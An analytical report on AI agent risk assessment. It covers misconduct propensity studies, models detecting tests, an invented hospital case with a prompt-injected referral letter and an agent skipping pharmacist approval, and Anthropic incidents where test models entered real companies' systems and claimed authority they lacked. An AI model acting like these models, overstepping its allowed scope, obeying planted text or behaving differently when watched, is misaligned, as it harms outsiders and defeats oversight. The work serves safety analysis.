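Suppose either of two causes can release a toxic gas, one with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.6. If they are independent faults, the probability of a release is 0.3 + 0.6 − (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.72, where the subtraction avoids double-counting the cases in which both faults occur. If they are attacks and the attacker can try only one, the attacker picks the one more likely to succeed, and the probability is 0.6. Stoelinga and colleagues reviewed six methods for combining fault trees with attack trees and found that the calculations in all six ignored this difference. They conclude that a joint tree needs two kinds of OR gate.

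Two kinds of cause may not be enough, because the probability also depends on what the attacker can do. Brown and Cox's attacker, who can research B before choosing, succeeds with probability 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.72, the same as for two independent faults. Learning in advance whether B would fail is as useful as being able to try both. A fault and an independent attack also give 0.72, since the attacker doesn't have to choose between them.

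An AI agent can often try again. If each attempt has a 0.1 chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.65. But the attempts may not be independent, and the same 10% chance on the first attempt can lead to very different totals:

| What determines success | Chance of success within ten attempts |
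|---|---|
| The system has a 10% chance of containing a weakness, and every attempt fails without it | 10% |
| Each attempt has a separate 10% chance | 65% |
| Exactly one of ten routes works, and the agent never repeats a route | 100% |

A test that stops after one attempt can't distinguish these cases. Testers need to let the agent continue for as long as it could in real use and record whether it changes its approach after a failure.

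Copies of the same model cause a related problem. Suppose three copies check code changes, and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss only 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If they missed exactly the same changes, all three would miss 1 in 10, and the second and third copies would add nothing. The copies have identical weights, so an error from training is likely to affect them all. Random variation in their answers makes their mistakes somewhat independent, but analysts would have to measure how much. As in Chen and Fleming's patent experiment, repeated tries may miss the same things more often than independent ones would.

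Shared weaknesses also affect how failures are spread over time. If 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, a company should expect one failure a day on average. If the failures are independent, its staff can deal with them as they occur. If all the copies react to the same trigger, there may be no failures for years and then 1,000 at once. The two cases have the same average but require different emergency plans.

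### Why propensity rates transfer poorly

A valve's failure rate also depends on conditions such as temperature, but engineers usually know which conditions matter and can test across the expected range. Researchers are still finding out which conditions matter for AI models.

The AISI study is one of the largest attempts to do so. Järviniemi, Makins and their colleagues collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 scenarios. In one scenario, the model chose which messages a chief executive saw, and could suppress one that recommended shutting it down. The researchers varied 12 features independently, including the model's instructions, whether its goals conflicted with those of the people around it, and how much irrelevant text it had to read.

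They estimated the effect of each feature with this formula, where P is the probability of misconduct:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂))

The starting point for a model and scenario is b, and each c is one feature's contribution. Adding to the exponent multiplies the odds of misconduct, P / (1 − P), so a feature's effect on the rate depends on the starting point. A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, but a rate of 33% to about 50%.

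Stated goals and goal conflicts had the most predictable effects. When either made a large difference, it increased misconduct in 92% of cases. Irrelevant text, by contrast, made Anthropic's models misbehave more often and Meta's less often, and had almost no effect on Google's. A developer therefore can't use one standard correction to convert the misconduct rate in a short, tidy test into a rate for a cluttered real task.

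The researchers typically saw no misconduct in the first versions of their scenarios and had to revise them until some appeared. The absolute rates therefore partly reflect how hard they searched, which is one reason to focus more on what raises or lowers a rate than on the rate itself. They reduced this bias by testing their revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of features, but it is unclear how well even the relative effects apply to ordinary use.

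#### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

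Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether recognising one changes how they behave. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say it was being tested. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. According to research summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the size and direction of the effect differ between models.

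*SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, illustrates the difficulty. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, or the most obvious hazards may have made it both suspicious and careful, with suspicion itself having no effect. In another example, a model was told to pour a liquid and suspected a test. It considered that the correct response might be to refuse, but then decided that it was probably supposed to pour for the test, and did so.

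If suspicion does cause the difference, its effect on the measured rate depends on how common it is. A model that suspected a test in one-fifth of episodes would have a measured rate of (0.2 × 24%) + (0.8 × 39%) = 36%, close to the 39% for unsuspecting episodes. If it suspected a test in every episode, the rate would be 24%. Testers can count how often a model voices its suspicion. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment test. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so such counts are a minimum. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

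Published tests may influence later models, much as a published ranking influences Brown and Cox's attacker. *A Model Organism* cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations during training, even when they don't mention being tested. If they behave more safely only in tests, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour will fall while the rate in real use stays the same.

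#### New versions and rare events

A rate may also become outdated when the developer releases another model, just as a valve's old failure data would no longer apply after a major redesign. In the simulated hacking challenges, the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1.

Rare behaviour is difficult to measure even for one version of a model in a fixed setting. If the model behaves well in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. A model that fails once in 100,000 tasks and performs a million tasks a day would still fail about ten times a day.

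Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from smaller tests by estimating the probability that each query produces the harmful behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, which let them forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This is useful for a company that is about to expand a service, but the new queries may also differ in kind from those tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the results varied substantially with the mix of prompts as well as the model.

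The mix of prompts matters most when an attacker writes them. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 produces dangerous instructions half the time and the others never do. A prompt picked at random has a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing the instructions, but an attacker who knows the right prompt has a 1 in 2 chance of getting them. Safety analysts might reasonably use the first figure for accidents and security analysts the second for misuse, although both describe the same model. Finding the prompt does not show how often ordinary users would come across it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) more generally distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability.

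### What each alternative gives up

Analysts can avoid some of these problems by using something other than a single probability, but they lose information each time.

**Attack feasibility.** Carmakers can rate how easy an attack would be without guessing who might attack. But two equally easy attacks may differ greatly in likelihood if one lets a thief sell the car and the other only switches on the wipers. To compare a feasibility rating with a failure rate, analysts would have to assume how many people will try the attack and how often. For an AI agent, the rating describes what the agent could do but not its tendency to do it.

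**Ratings conditional on an attempt.** Analysts can instead estimate the chance that an attack succeeds if someone tries it. For an agent, they could ask how often the safeguards would stop it if it tried to upload malicious code. This is easier to test, because testers can instruct a model to make the attempt. Analysts still wouldn't know how many attempts to expect, and the chance of success may depend on who makes them. Brown and Cox point out that a patient attacker waits for a good opportunity and so succeeds more often than an impatient one against the same defences.

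Pieters and colleagues try to supply the missing frequency. In their framework, if a threat occurs four times in ten years and causes damage half the time, it causes damage 0.2 times a year. If the damage is €1,000 each time, the risk is €200 a year. For accidents, the frequency can come from records. For targeted attacks, they derive it from the attacker's resources and the strategy a rational attacker would choose. This gives safety and security results the same unit, but the security figure is only as reliable as the assumptions about the attacker.

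**Ranges and robust decisions.** Brown and Cox recommend listing the probabilities that are consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the option with the least bad worst case. In their example, the defender may not know what the attacker can research. Their figures give these expected numbers of deaths:

| What the attacker can research | Defend only B | Split the defence |
|---|---|---|
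| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| A and B | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes that the attacker chooses A if both attacks would work. Splitting the defence is the robust choice because its worst result is 144,000 deaths, compared with 342,000. However, it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker turns out to be unable to research anything. The method also depends on the defender's list of possibilities, which may omit an option the attacker has.

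The table also contradicts one of Brown and Cox's remarks. They say the last case has the lowest risk, because an attacker who learns that neither attack would work doesn't attack. There are fewer attacks in that case, but all of them succeed, and more people die than when the attacker can't do any research.

STPA leaves out likelihood, so its analysts can rate scenarios by severity alone and don't need to compare how likely a sticking valve, a bribed employee and a reckless agent are. But a company that can't afford to deal with every serious scenario may have to choose between spending money on a very unlikely disaster and spending it on one that could happen next week.

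**Quantitative AI risk models.** *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) adapts the probabilistic methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries to AI. It combines a systematic search for hazards, models of the causal steps that lead to harm, and a procedure for recording uncertainty and the assessors' reasoning. A workbook guides assessors through the process. The method's advantage over an informal estimate is that other people can see which assumption produced a number and dispute it.

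SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has applied quantitative modelling to the use of AI in cyberattacks. Analysts divide an attack into steps, estimate a probability for each and combine the estimates. Carlucci and colleagues say this is feasible for cyberattacks because security specialists already have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of data on attackers. For loss of control over an AI system, they say, there is no accepted list of steps and no catastrophic precedent, and tests of propensity are too immature to provide reliable figures. One of the four researchers works at SaferAI, so the criticism comes partly from inside the organisation.

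Small errors also grow when analysts multiply the probabilities of many steps. If they estimate that each step of a five-step attack succeeds with probability 0.4, they will calculate that the whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time. If the true probability for each step is 0.6, the attack succeeds almost 8% of the time. The estimate is even less reliable when an agent can replace a blocked step with another one, because the analysts have calculated the probability of only one route.

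A rough range may still be enough to make a decision. Brown and Cox note that more information has no value if it cannot change what anyone does. Suppose isolating a test network costs $10,000 and would prevent an incident costing $1 million. Isolation is worthwhile if the chance of the incident is above 1%. If the developer's tests suggest a chance between 3% and 60%, it should isolate the network without paying for more precise tests. If the tests suggest a chance between 0.1% and 5%, further tests could change the decision, provided those tests resemble the conditions in which the agent will work.

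## Can one analysis cover harm that a person and an agent cause together?

In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI agent to prepare medication orders. A pharmacist must approve each order before an automated system dispenses the drug. One evening the system dispenses 60 milligrams of a strong painkiller, without a pharmacist's approval, for a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The limit for this drug is 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, so the dose is three times the safe maximum for the child.

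A database fault, a thief, an outsider, the agent's own tendencies or a hurried manager could each have led to this. Analysts using STPA would try to find all these causes in advance.

### The hospital's control structure

The hospital wants to prevent three losses: a patient is injured or dies, a patient suffers because a medicine comes too late, and drugs reach people without a prescription. One hazard is that the dispensing system gives out more of a drug than the patient's limit allows. This wording covers both a software fault and a theft because it follows Leveson and Thomas's advice to leave words such as "accidental" and "unintended" out of hazard descriptions.

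The control structure has four levels:

| Controller | What it directs | Commands | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Pharmacist and agent | Sets rules, staffing and priorities | Number of orders waiting, reports of errors |
| Pharmacist | Agent | Approves, changes or rejects an order | The draft order and the patient's details |
| Agent | Dispensing system | Releases an order | Patient records, letters, messages from staff, approvals |
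| Dispensing system | Drug drawers | Opens a drawer | Number of doses left |

The diagram already shows a weakness. The pharmacist's approval goes to the agent, and the dispensing system carries out any release command the agent sends. Only the agent's written instructions require a pharmacist to approve the release first.

One unsafe control action is the agent releasing an order above the safe dose without approval. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep such entries even when an existing safeguard, here the approval rule, should prevent them, because the safeguard may not work.

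### Five causes of one command

A loss scenario for this command has to explain both why the dose was too high and why the agent did not wait for approval. Here are five, all invented:

- The corrupted record: a database fault mixes up two patients. The child's order now shows an adult's weight of 60 kilograms and the approval that a pharmacist gave for the adult. The agent calculates a dose of 60 milligrams and releases it.
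- The lie: a nurse who plans to steal the surplus tells the agent that the child weighs 60 kilograms and that the pharmacist has approved the order by telephone.
- The planted text: a referral letter from outside the hospital contains a passage meant for AI systems. It states that a specialist has set the dose at 60 milligrams and that the pharmacy has already agreed.
- The preference for speed: the agent mistakenly puts the usual adult dose in its draft, the kind of slip that the pharmacist is there to catch. Training has rewarded the agent for finishing quickly, and the queue for approval is long. The agent releases the draft, although its information shows that nobody has approved it.
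- The backlog message: the draft contains the same slip. A manager with 300 orders waiting tells the agent to clear the backlog tonight, "whatever it takes". The manager means that pharmacists may work overtime, but the agent reads the message as permission to skip approval.

Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller issues an unsafe command: it breaks down, its decision rule is flawed, another controller gives it an unsafe instruction, or its process model is wrong. The corrupted record, the lie and the planted text all give the agent a wrong process model, in which the order has approval. The preference for speed is a flaw in the decision rule. The backlog message is an unsafe instruction, but the agent's decision rule is also flawed, since a more cautious agent would have asked the manager what the message meant.

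To include attackers, analysts also ask how an adversary could cause each flaw. That question leads them from the database fault to the nurse and the letter, but not to an agent that puts speed first. The AI-specific prompts by Barrett and colleagues do lead to that agent, because they include an AI that ranks its goals differently from its supervisors. But they leave out malicious people, layers of management, and AI systems that act as controllers, so they are little help with the nurse, the letter or the manager. An analyst would need both sets of questions to find all five scenarios.

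### Which constraints stop all five

The hospital could respond by constraining the dispensing system, the agent, or the people and documents that influence the agent. The table shows which scenarios each constraint would stop.

| Constraint | Corrupted record | Lie | Planted text | Preference for speed | Backlog message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dispensing system needs an approval direct from the pharmacist, for this patient and this dose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
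| The dispensing system checks the dose against a weight from a bedside scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software looks for mixed-up records | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The agent's instructions tell it to trust approvals only from the pharmacist's account | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| A filter looks for instructions in incoming letters | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| The developer trains the agent to wait when it is under pressure | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
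| Managers cannot send messages to the agent | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The two constraints at the top work against all five scenarios because each ends in the same release command, which the dispensing system checks regardless of what led to it. They work only if the agent cannot change the dispensing system's settings or use the pharmacist's login. Otherwise, the approval would again depend on how the agent behaves.

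Stopping the unsafe command does not always prevent the hazard. After the database mix-up, the pharmacist also sees a weight of 60 kilograms and may approve 60 milligrams. The order then has a valid approval, but the dose is still three times the limit, and only the bedside scale would reveal the error.

The backlog message can also cause harm through the pharmacist. If the agent can no longer skip approval, the manager may press the pharmacist to get through the 300 orders in two hours. With only 24 seconds for each order, the pharmacist may approve the child's without reading it. Analysts would record this as a different unsafe control action, in which the pharmacist approves an excessive dose, and would look for its causes separately.

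Narrower constraints remain useful because the agent has other commands. An attacker might use the planted text to make the agent send the child's medical record to a stranger, and a check on the drug drawers would not prevent that. A good filter for letters could, because it protects many commands from planted text. The check on the dispensing system is still useful because it guards against harmful dispensing commands that have other causes. A hospital that gives its agent ten kinds of command may need some constraints of each type.

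### The same scenarios sorted by intent

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The corrupted record is a mistake, because the agent had no sign that the dose would do harm. The lie is misuse, and the planted text is closest to misuse, although the attacker is an outsider rather than the user. The preference for speed counts as misalignment if the agent had enough information to see the danger of skipping the check. The excessive dose in its draft was still a mistake, so this scenario has two parts to classify.

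The case of the backlog message does not fit clearly into one category. The agent made a mistake if it misunderstood the manager, but it was misaligned if its information showed that the approval rule protects patients and it chose the interpretation that let it finish. The manager was careless but intended no harm, so misuse does not fit. One could also call the case structural, since the staff shortage, the vague message and the agent's authority to release drugs all contributed.

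Suppose the hospital gives each category to a different team. The security team finds no attacker. The team that tests the agent's conduct finds that the agent followed a manager's instruction. The team that looks for errors finds that the patient's record was correct and that a pharmacist should have caught the slip in the draft. Each team could reasonably end its investigation there. In the STPA, the scenario stays attached to the release command whatever its category, and the hospital can install the check on the dispensing system without determining what the agent understood.

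Sorting by intent still helps the hospital decide how to respond. It would discipline the nurse, repair the database and ask the developer to retrain an agent that puts speed first. Sorting also does not rule out the best remedy, because a team responsible for misalignment might also have thought of the check on the dispensing system. Shah and colleagues advise applying the measures for each component of a mixed case, which would work for the backlog message if somebody first recognised it as mixed.

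The hospital could find out which component mattered more by replaying the evening with a clearer message, such as "clear the backlog, but the approval rule still applies". If the agent then waited, it had probably misunderstood the original message. If it kept releasing orders, the fault would lie in its priorities.

### Four real incidents

Anthropic ran experiments of this kind on its own models after they had broken into outside organisations' systems. The PyPI incident was one of four that Anthropic examined in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computers. The same outside partner built all four exercises. Every prompt included the false statement that the model had no internet access, and none specified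 which systems it was allowed to enter.

| Model | Difficulty in the exercise | How the model treated the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut itself off from its target, and the command for giving up did not work | As part of the exercise | The model used up its allowance of text |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | The model could not find the hidden information, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | As real, but part of the exercise | The real company's system stopped responding |
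| Mythos 5 | The model's plan depended on a public software repository | As a simulation | The session ran out of time |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | As a sealed copy of the internet | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Three control loops are enough to describe what went wrong. In the outermost loop, Anthropic and its partner controlled the test environment. They could start a run or hold it back, but they needed to know whether the environment was isolated to make that choice safely. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew that a configuration error had left the connection open. Leveson and Thomas warn about such arrangements because two controllers of the same process may make wrong assumptions about what the other has done.

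In the middle loop, the people running the test controlled the model. Their commands were to prompt it and to end the run, and their feedback was the transcript of what it did. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to intervene. But Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had ended. The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, and the company discovered it in August.

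In the innermost loop, the model sent commands to whatever computers it could reach and received their replies. Its process model was wrong from the start because the prompt repeated the supervisors' false belief that the environment was sealed. The replies could have corrected this belief, but the models often discounted them. Anthropic showed the replies from Mythos 5's run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated the replies as real about 1% of the time.

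Opus 4.7 is the closest real counterpart to the agent with the backlog message. It recognised that the company was real but took the fact that it could reach the company's website, together with the matching name, as a sign that the attack was allowed. Anthropic replayed the run with different additions and measured how often the model went on to act against the company's system:

| Addition to the replay | Share of replays in which the model acted |
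|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, unlike evidence that the target was real, which made almost none. Most of the remaining activity after the notice was only reading. When asked whether it had authorisation, Opus 4.7 said yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that it did not cover one. The model raised ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.

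This suggests a further constraint for the hospital, that before the agent releases anything, it must name the person who waived the approval rule. However, Anthropic's questions came from people who interrupted the run, so the result does not show that a standing instruction would work as well.

### What an earlier analysis could have found

Suppose someone had carried out an STPA of these exercises in 2025. An obvious hazard to list would be that a model told to break into computers can reach computers outside the exercise. The analysts would then work out when it is unsafe to start or continue a run. They would have four cases to consider, depending on whether the environment is isolated and whether the model can reach its target. The most worrying case is a model that can reach the internet but not its target, because it still has a task and has other places to look. The early version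 of Opus 4.6 and the internal research model both ended up in that position.

From there, the analysts could plausibly have found several missing controls without knowing anything about how Claude reasons:

- Nobody had to prove that the environment was isolated before a run began.
- The prompt gave the model a claim about its surroundings but no limits on what it could enter.
- A model with an impossible task had no reliable way to give up.
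- Nobody watched the runs as they happened.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes practices the company adopted afterwards that address most of this list. Testers should verify isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the exercise has a solution, state what is in and out of scope, and use a live monitor that ends any run that goes out of scope. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network and makes the claim false.

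Replays give some idea of how much these measures would have helped. When the internal research model had a working command for giving up and a promise that it would not lose marks for using it, it always abandoned the exercise within four turns of finding that its target had gone. With Mythos 5, Anthropic added a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. A statement of scope at the start of a run of nearly 1,900 actions might therefore have had little effect. Isolation would have prevented all four incidents, much as the check on the dispensing system stops all five hospital scenarios.

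Other findings were clear only in hindsight. Analysts could have listed the possibility that a model would explain away signs that a system was real, since Anthropic had already seen milder cases. In a business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices after describing the practice as unethical. But analysts could not have told from a control structure how strong this habit would be in Mythos 5. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal it either, because they had never combined mixed signs about whether a system was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution.

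Anthropic also traced part of the problem to a training decision. It had prepared some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and some weak evidence suggested that the tasks made models lazy. Alignment tests at the time showed only a small difference between the versions, within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. An STPA of the test environment would not have included this decision unless the analysts had extended the diagram to the people who train the model.

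This example may also give STPA too much credit, because it is easy to draw the right three loops for an accident that has already happened. An analysis in 2025 would have contained many other scenarios, and somebody would have had to pick out the unverified connection and commit resources to checking it. In April 2026, Anthropic began a large effort to strengthen its security and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says that effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. STPA could have helped only if someone had first decided to analyse these evaluations.

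The measures that Anthropic had recommended in July, such as checking internet connections, monitoring runs and stating the scope, remained sound after it reclassified the incidents as misalignment. Diagnosing intent also led it to add tests for biased reasoning and recklessness, and strengthened the case for more training in when to stop. An analysis that stopped at the open connection would have led to repairs to the test environment but left the model's habit in place for its next task.

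### Blame, deterrence, likelihood and the boundary

STPA identifies missing controls but doesn't determine who is to blame for the harm. In the backlog case, the hospital may have to decide whether the manager, the agent's developer or whoever let the agent release drugs should answer for the child's injury. In July, Anthropic took what engineers call a blameless approach, planning its repairs as if it were solely responsible. This encourages people to report what happened and avoids delay, but a company whose systems were entered can't learn from it which of the two partners should have checked the connection.

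Deterrence also depends on intent. A nurse who fails to get extra painkillers from the dispensing system may try the ward cupboard, but the threat of dismissal may deter both attempts. Threats have no effect on a database. Retraining may change an agent's behaviour, but the developer has to know which behaviour to correct. The hospital therefore needs records that show who told the agent what, and which information the agent relied on when it released the order. Analysts can require these records from the start, but the records will not prevent the first overdose.

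The analysis also doesn't estimate how likely each of the five scenarios is. This matters less where a single constraint stops them all, because the hospital can install it without deciding which cause is most probable. But if the hospital can afford only one of two narrower measures, a filter for letters or a search for mixed-up records, the analysis doesn't show which one to buy.

Finally, analysts can overlook harm that falls outside the boundary they draw. Leveson and Thomas suggest drawing it around the parts of a system over which its designers have some control. The hospital's analysts would consider its own patients and staff, but perhaps not the patients of other hospitals that use the same agent and receive the same faulty update. Outsiders are even easier to overlook in a capture-the-flag exercise, because the companies inside it are fictional. Yet 15 outside systems installed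 Mythos 5's package, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new software. Nobody planning the exercise would have asked those companies which losses to consider. In the incidents disclosed in July, the models entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

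## When do safety and security measures work against each other, and does this happen with AI?

The hospital's check on its dispensing system would stop all five overdoses, but it could also delay a medicine that a patient needs urgently. For example, the drawer would stay shut if the only pharmacist on duty couldn't log in at three in the morning.

Researchers distinguish four relations between safety and security. A family's house can illustrate all of them:

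| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonism | A measure that serves one aim harms the other | A locked door keeps burglars out but traps the family in a fire |
| Mutual reinforcement | A measure that serves one aim also helps the other | A fire door slows the spread of a fire and is harder to break down |
| Conditional dependency | One aim can be met only if the other is | A lock keeps burglars out only if it doesn't break when someone turns the key |
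| Independence | Neither aim affects the other | A smoke alarm in the kitchen has no effect on a padlock on the shed |

Stoelinga and colleagues regard conditional dependency as always present, because security devices have to work and safety devices have to resist tampering. They also find the definitions too loose, since it is unclear whether the relations hold between requirements, measures or something else. The difference matters in practice because the requirements "the family can get out" and "burglars can't get in" are compatible, and conflict only if the family chooses a lock that needs a key on the inside. A lock with a knob on the inside would satisfy both, unless a burglar can break the glass beside it and reach the knob.

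### The reinforced cockpit door

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required large airliners to have cockpit doors that resist gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), a report by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, recounts the decision. An American team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants considered how stronger doors would affect safety and judged the added risks small compared with the danger of an intruder at the controls.

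Regulators allowed for pilots who fall ill. On the Airbus A320 in the Germanwings crash, a crew member outside the cockpit could type a normal code, which sounded a buzzer for one second and left the pilots to decide whether to open the door. An emergency code sounded the buzzer for 15 seconds and, if nobody in the cockpit reacted, unlocked the door for five seconds. A pilot could prevent this by moving a switch to "lock", which also disabled the keypad for five minutes. The pilot could repeat this as often as necessary.

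The design relies on the pilot's reaction to distinguish an emergency from an attack. If a hijacker forces a flight attendant to reveal the emergency code, a conscious pilot can keep the door locked. If the pilot has fainted, nobody touches the switch and the crew can get in. But the crew cannot get in if a conscious pilot keeps the door locked in order to crash the aircraft.

On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. About half a minute later, the co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He kept the cockpit door locked and ignored the buzzer, four intercom calls, knocking and finally violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps about ten minutes after the descent began, killing all 150 people on board. The investigators found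 no fault in any of the aircraft's systems.

They concluded that regulators had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit, although a crash 16 months earlier had been a warning. In November 2013, the captain of a Mozambican airliner was alone in the cockpit when someone three times selected a descent to the ground. The voice recorder captured repeated knocking, and the crash killed 33 people.

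The same kind of barrier can also protect an aircraft from its own pilot. In March 2012, a JetBlue captain became incoherent during a flight and walked out of the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain to help, and passengers restrained the first captain when he tried to get back in with his entry code. A locked door does harm, however, if the dangerous person is inside the cockpit, and the BEA notes that a "door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides."

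An open door would not guarantee a rescue either. In 1999, a relief co-pilot alone in the cockpit of an EgyptAir Boeing 767 put it into a dive, for reasons investigators could not determine. The captain got back in and tried to pull the nose up while the co-pilot kept pushing it down. All 217 people on board died.

The BEA considered three ways to let a pilot back into the cockpit. Airlines could fit a fingerprint reader, have the departing pilot take a key, or move the reinforced door behind the lavatory so that pilots never have to leave the protected area. It concluded that such changes would either weaken security, since a hijacker might take the key, for example, or add cost with little security benefit. The BEA regarded hijacking as the greater threat and recommended no change to the doors. Its recommendations dealt mainly with pilots' mental health, their loss of income if they are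 unfit to fly, and the limits of medical confidentiality.

### A rule that changed twice

Three days after the crash, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. When one pilot goes to the lavatory, a flight attendant can wait in the cockpit and open the door from inside. The BEA thought that another person's presence might also interrupt a suicidal pilot's thinking. However, resolving one conflict this way may create another, because it brings an extra person into the part of the aircraft that the door is supposed to protect.

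The agency surveyed the industry about this in early 2016. EASA's *Summary of survey results on Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation* (2016) reports 3,784 responses from people and organisations, 86% of them from individual pilots. To stop the pilots from dominating the result, the agency counted every airline, authority and trade association but only a sample of individuals. Of the resulting 268 respondents, 165 did not consider the measure effective and appropriate, 81 did, and 22 had no opinion. Among respondents who saw new risks, the most common objection was that the rule harmed security. Others mentioned distraction and stress for the cabin crew.

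These were opinions, and the agency warned that they might not be representative. A task force set up after the crash had looked for reports of incidents caused by cabin crew in the cockpit and found none. Even so, the agency withdrew its recommendation in July 2016 and advised each airline to assess the risks and decide for itself.

An accidental case later supported the original rule. In February 2024, the co-pilot of a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville fainted while the captain was in the lavatory. The aircraft flew on autopilot for ten minutes with 205 people on board and nobody conscious at the controls (Stambaugh, 2025, *Lufthansa flight flew without a pilot for 10 minutes after copilot fainted*). The captain used the emergency code after several failed attempts to get in (The Express Tribune, 2025, *Lufthansa flight left pilotless for 10 minutes*).

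In May 2026, the agency again recommended two people in the cockpit at all times. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) cites the Lufthansa case, the Germanwings crash and two other events. It adds that, in the experience of airlines and authorities with such a rule, the rule has not created safety risks greater than the risk of locking a pilot out. To limit the dangers the rule introduces, only qualified pilots may sit in a pilot's seat, the crew should keep the door open as briefly as possible, and a flight attendant should have adequate experience and training before taking on the task. The recommendation is still not mandatory, and an authority can accept another solution if the airline shows that it is equally safe.

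Regulators first introduced the rule because of a deliberate crash and brought it back mainly to deal with illness. The second person can open the door in either case, so airlines don't have to decide which is more likely. The rule protects less well against a deliberate act, though. The BEA notes that pilots have crashed aircraft on purpose with a colleague beside them.

### Attempts to measure the conflicts

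The aviation industry has tried to find out how widespread such conflicts are. Broom (2023), in *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, identified eight areas of aviation safety that security measures affect, from aircraft design to cargo handling. In EASA's *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, completed in September 2025, researchers on the same project then assessed 36 security measures. They interviewed 34 people from the industry and rated each measure's effect on safety as positive, neutral or negative, with a separate label for indirect effects, such as extra workload, that could contribute to an accident.

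They found that a few measures directly harmed safety. One was the cockpit door, and another was anti-drone equipment, which could interfere with aircraft navigation. Most measures affected safety only indirectly. Before a flight, for example, cabin crew may have to check the life jackets and emergency exits for safety and search the cabin for prohibited items during a short stop at the gate. Of the 27 crew members who answered a survey, 77% disagreed that their training dealt effectively with conflicts between safety and security.

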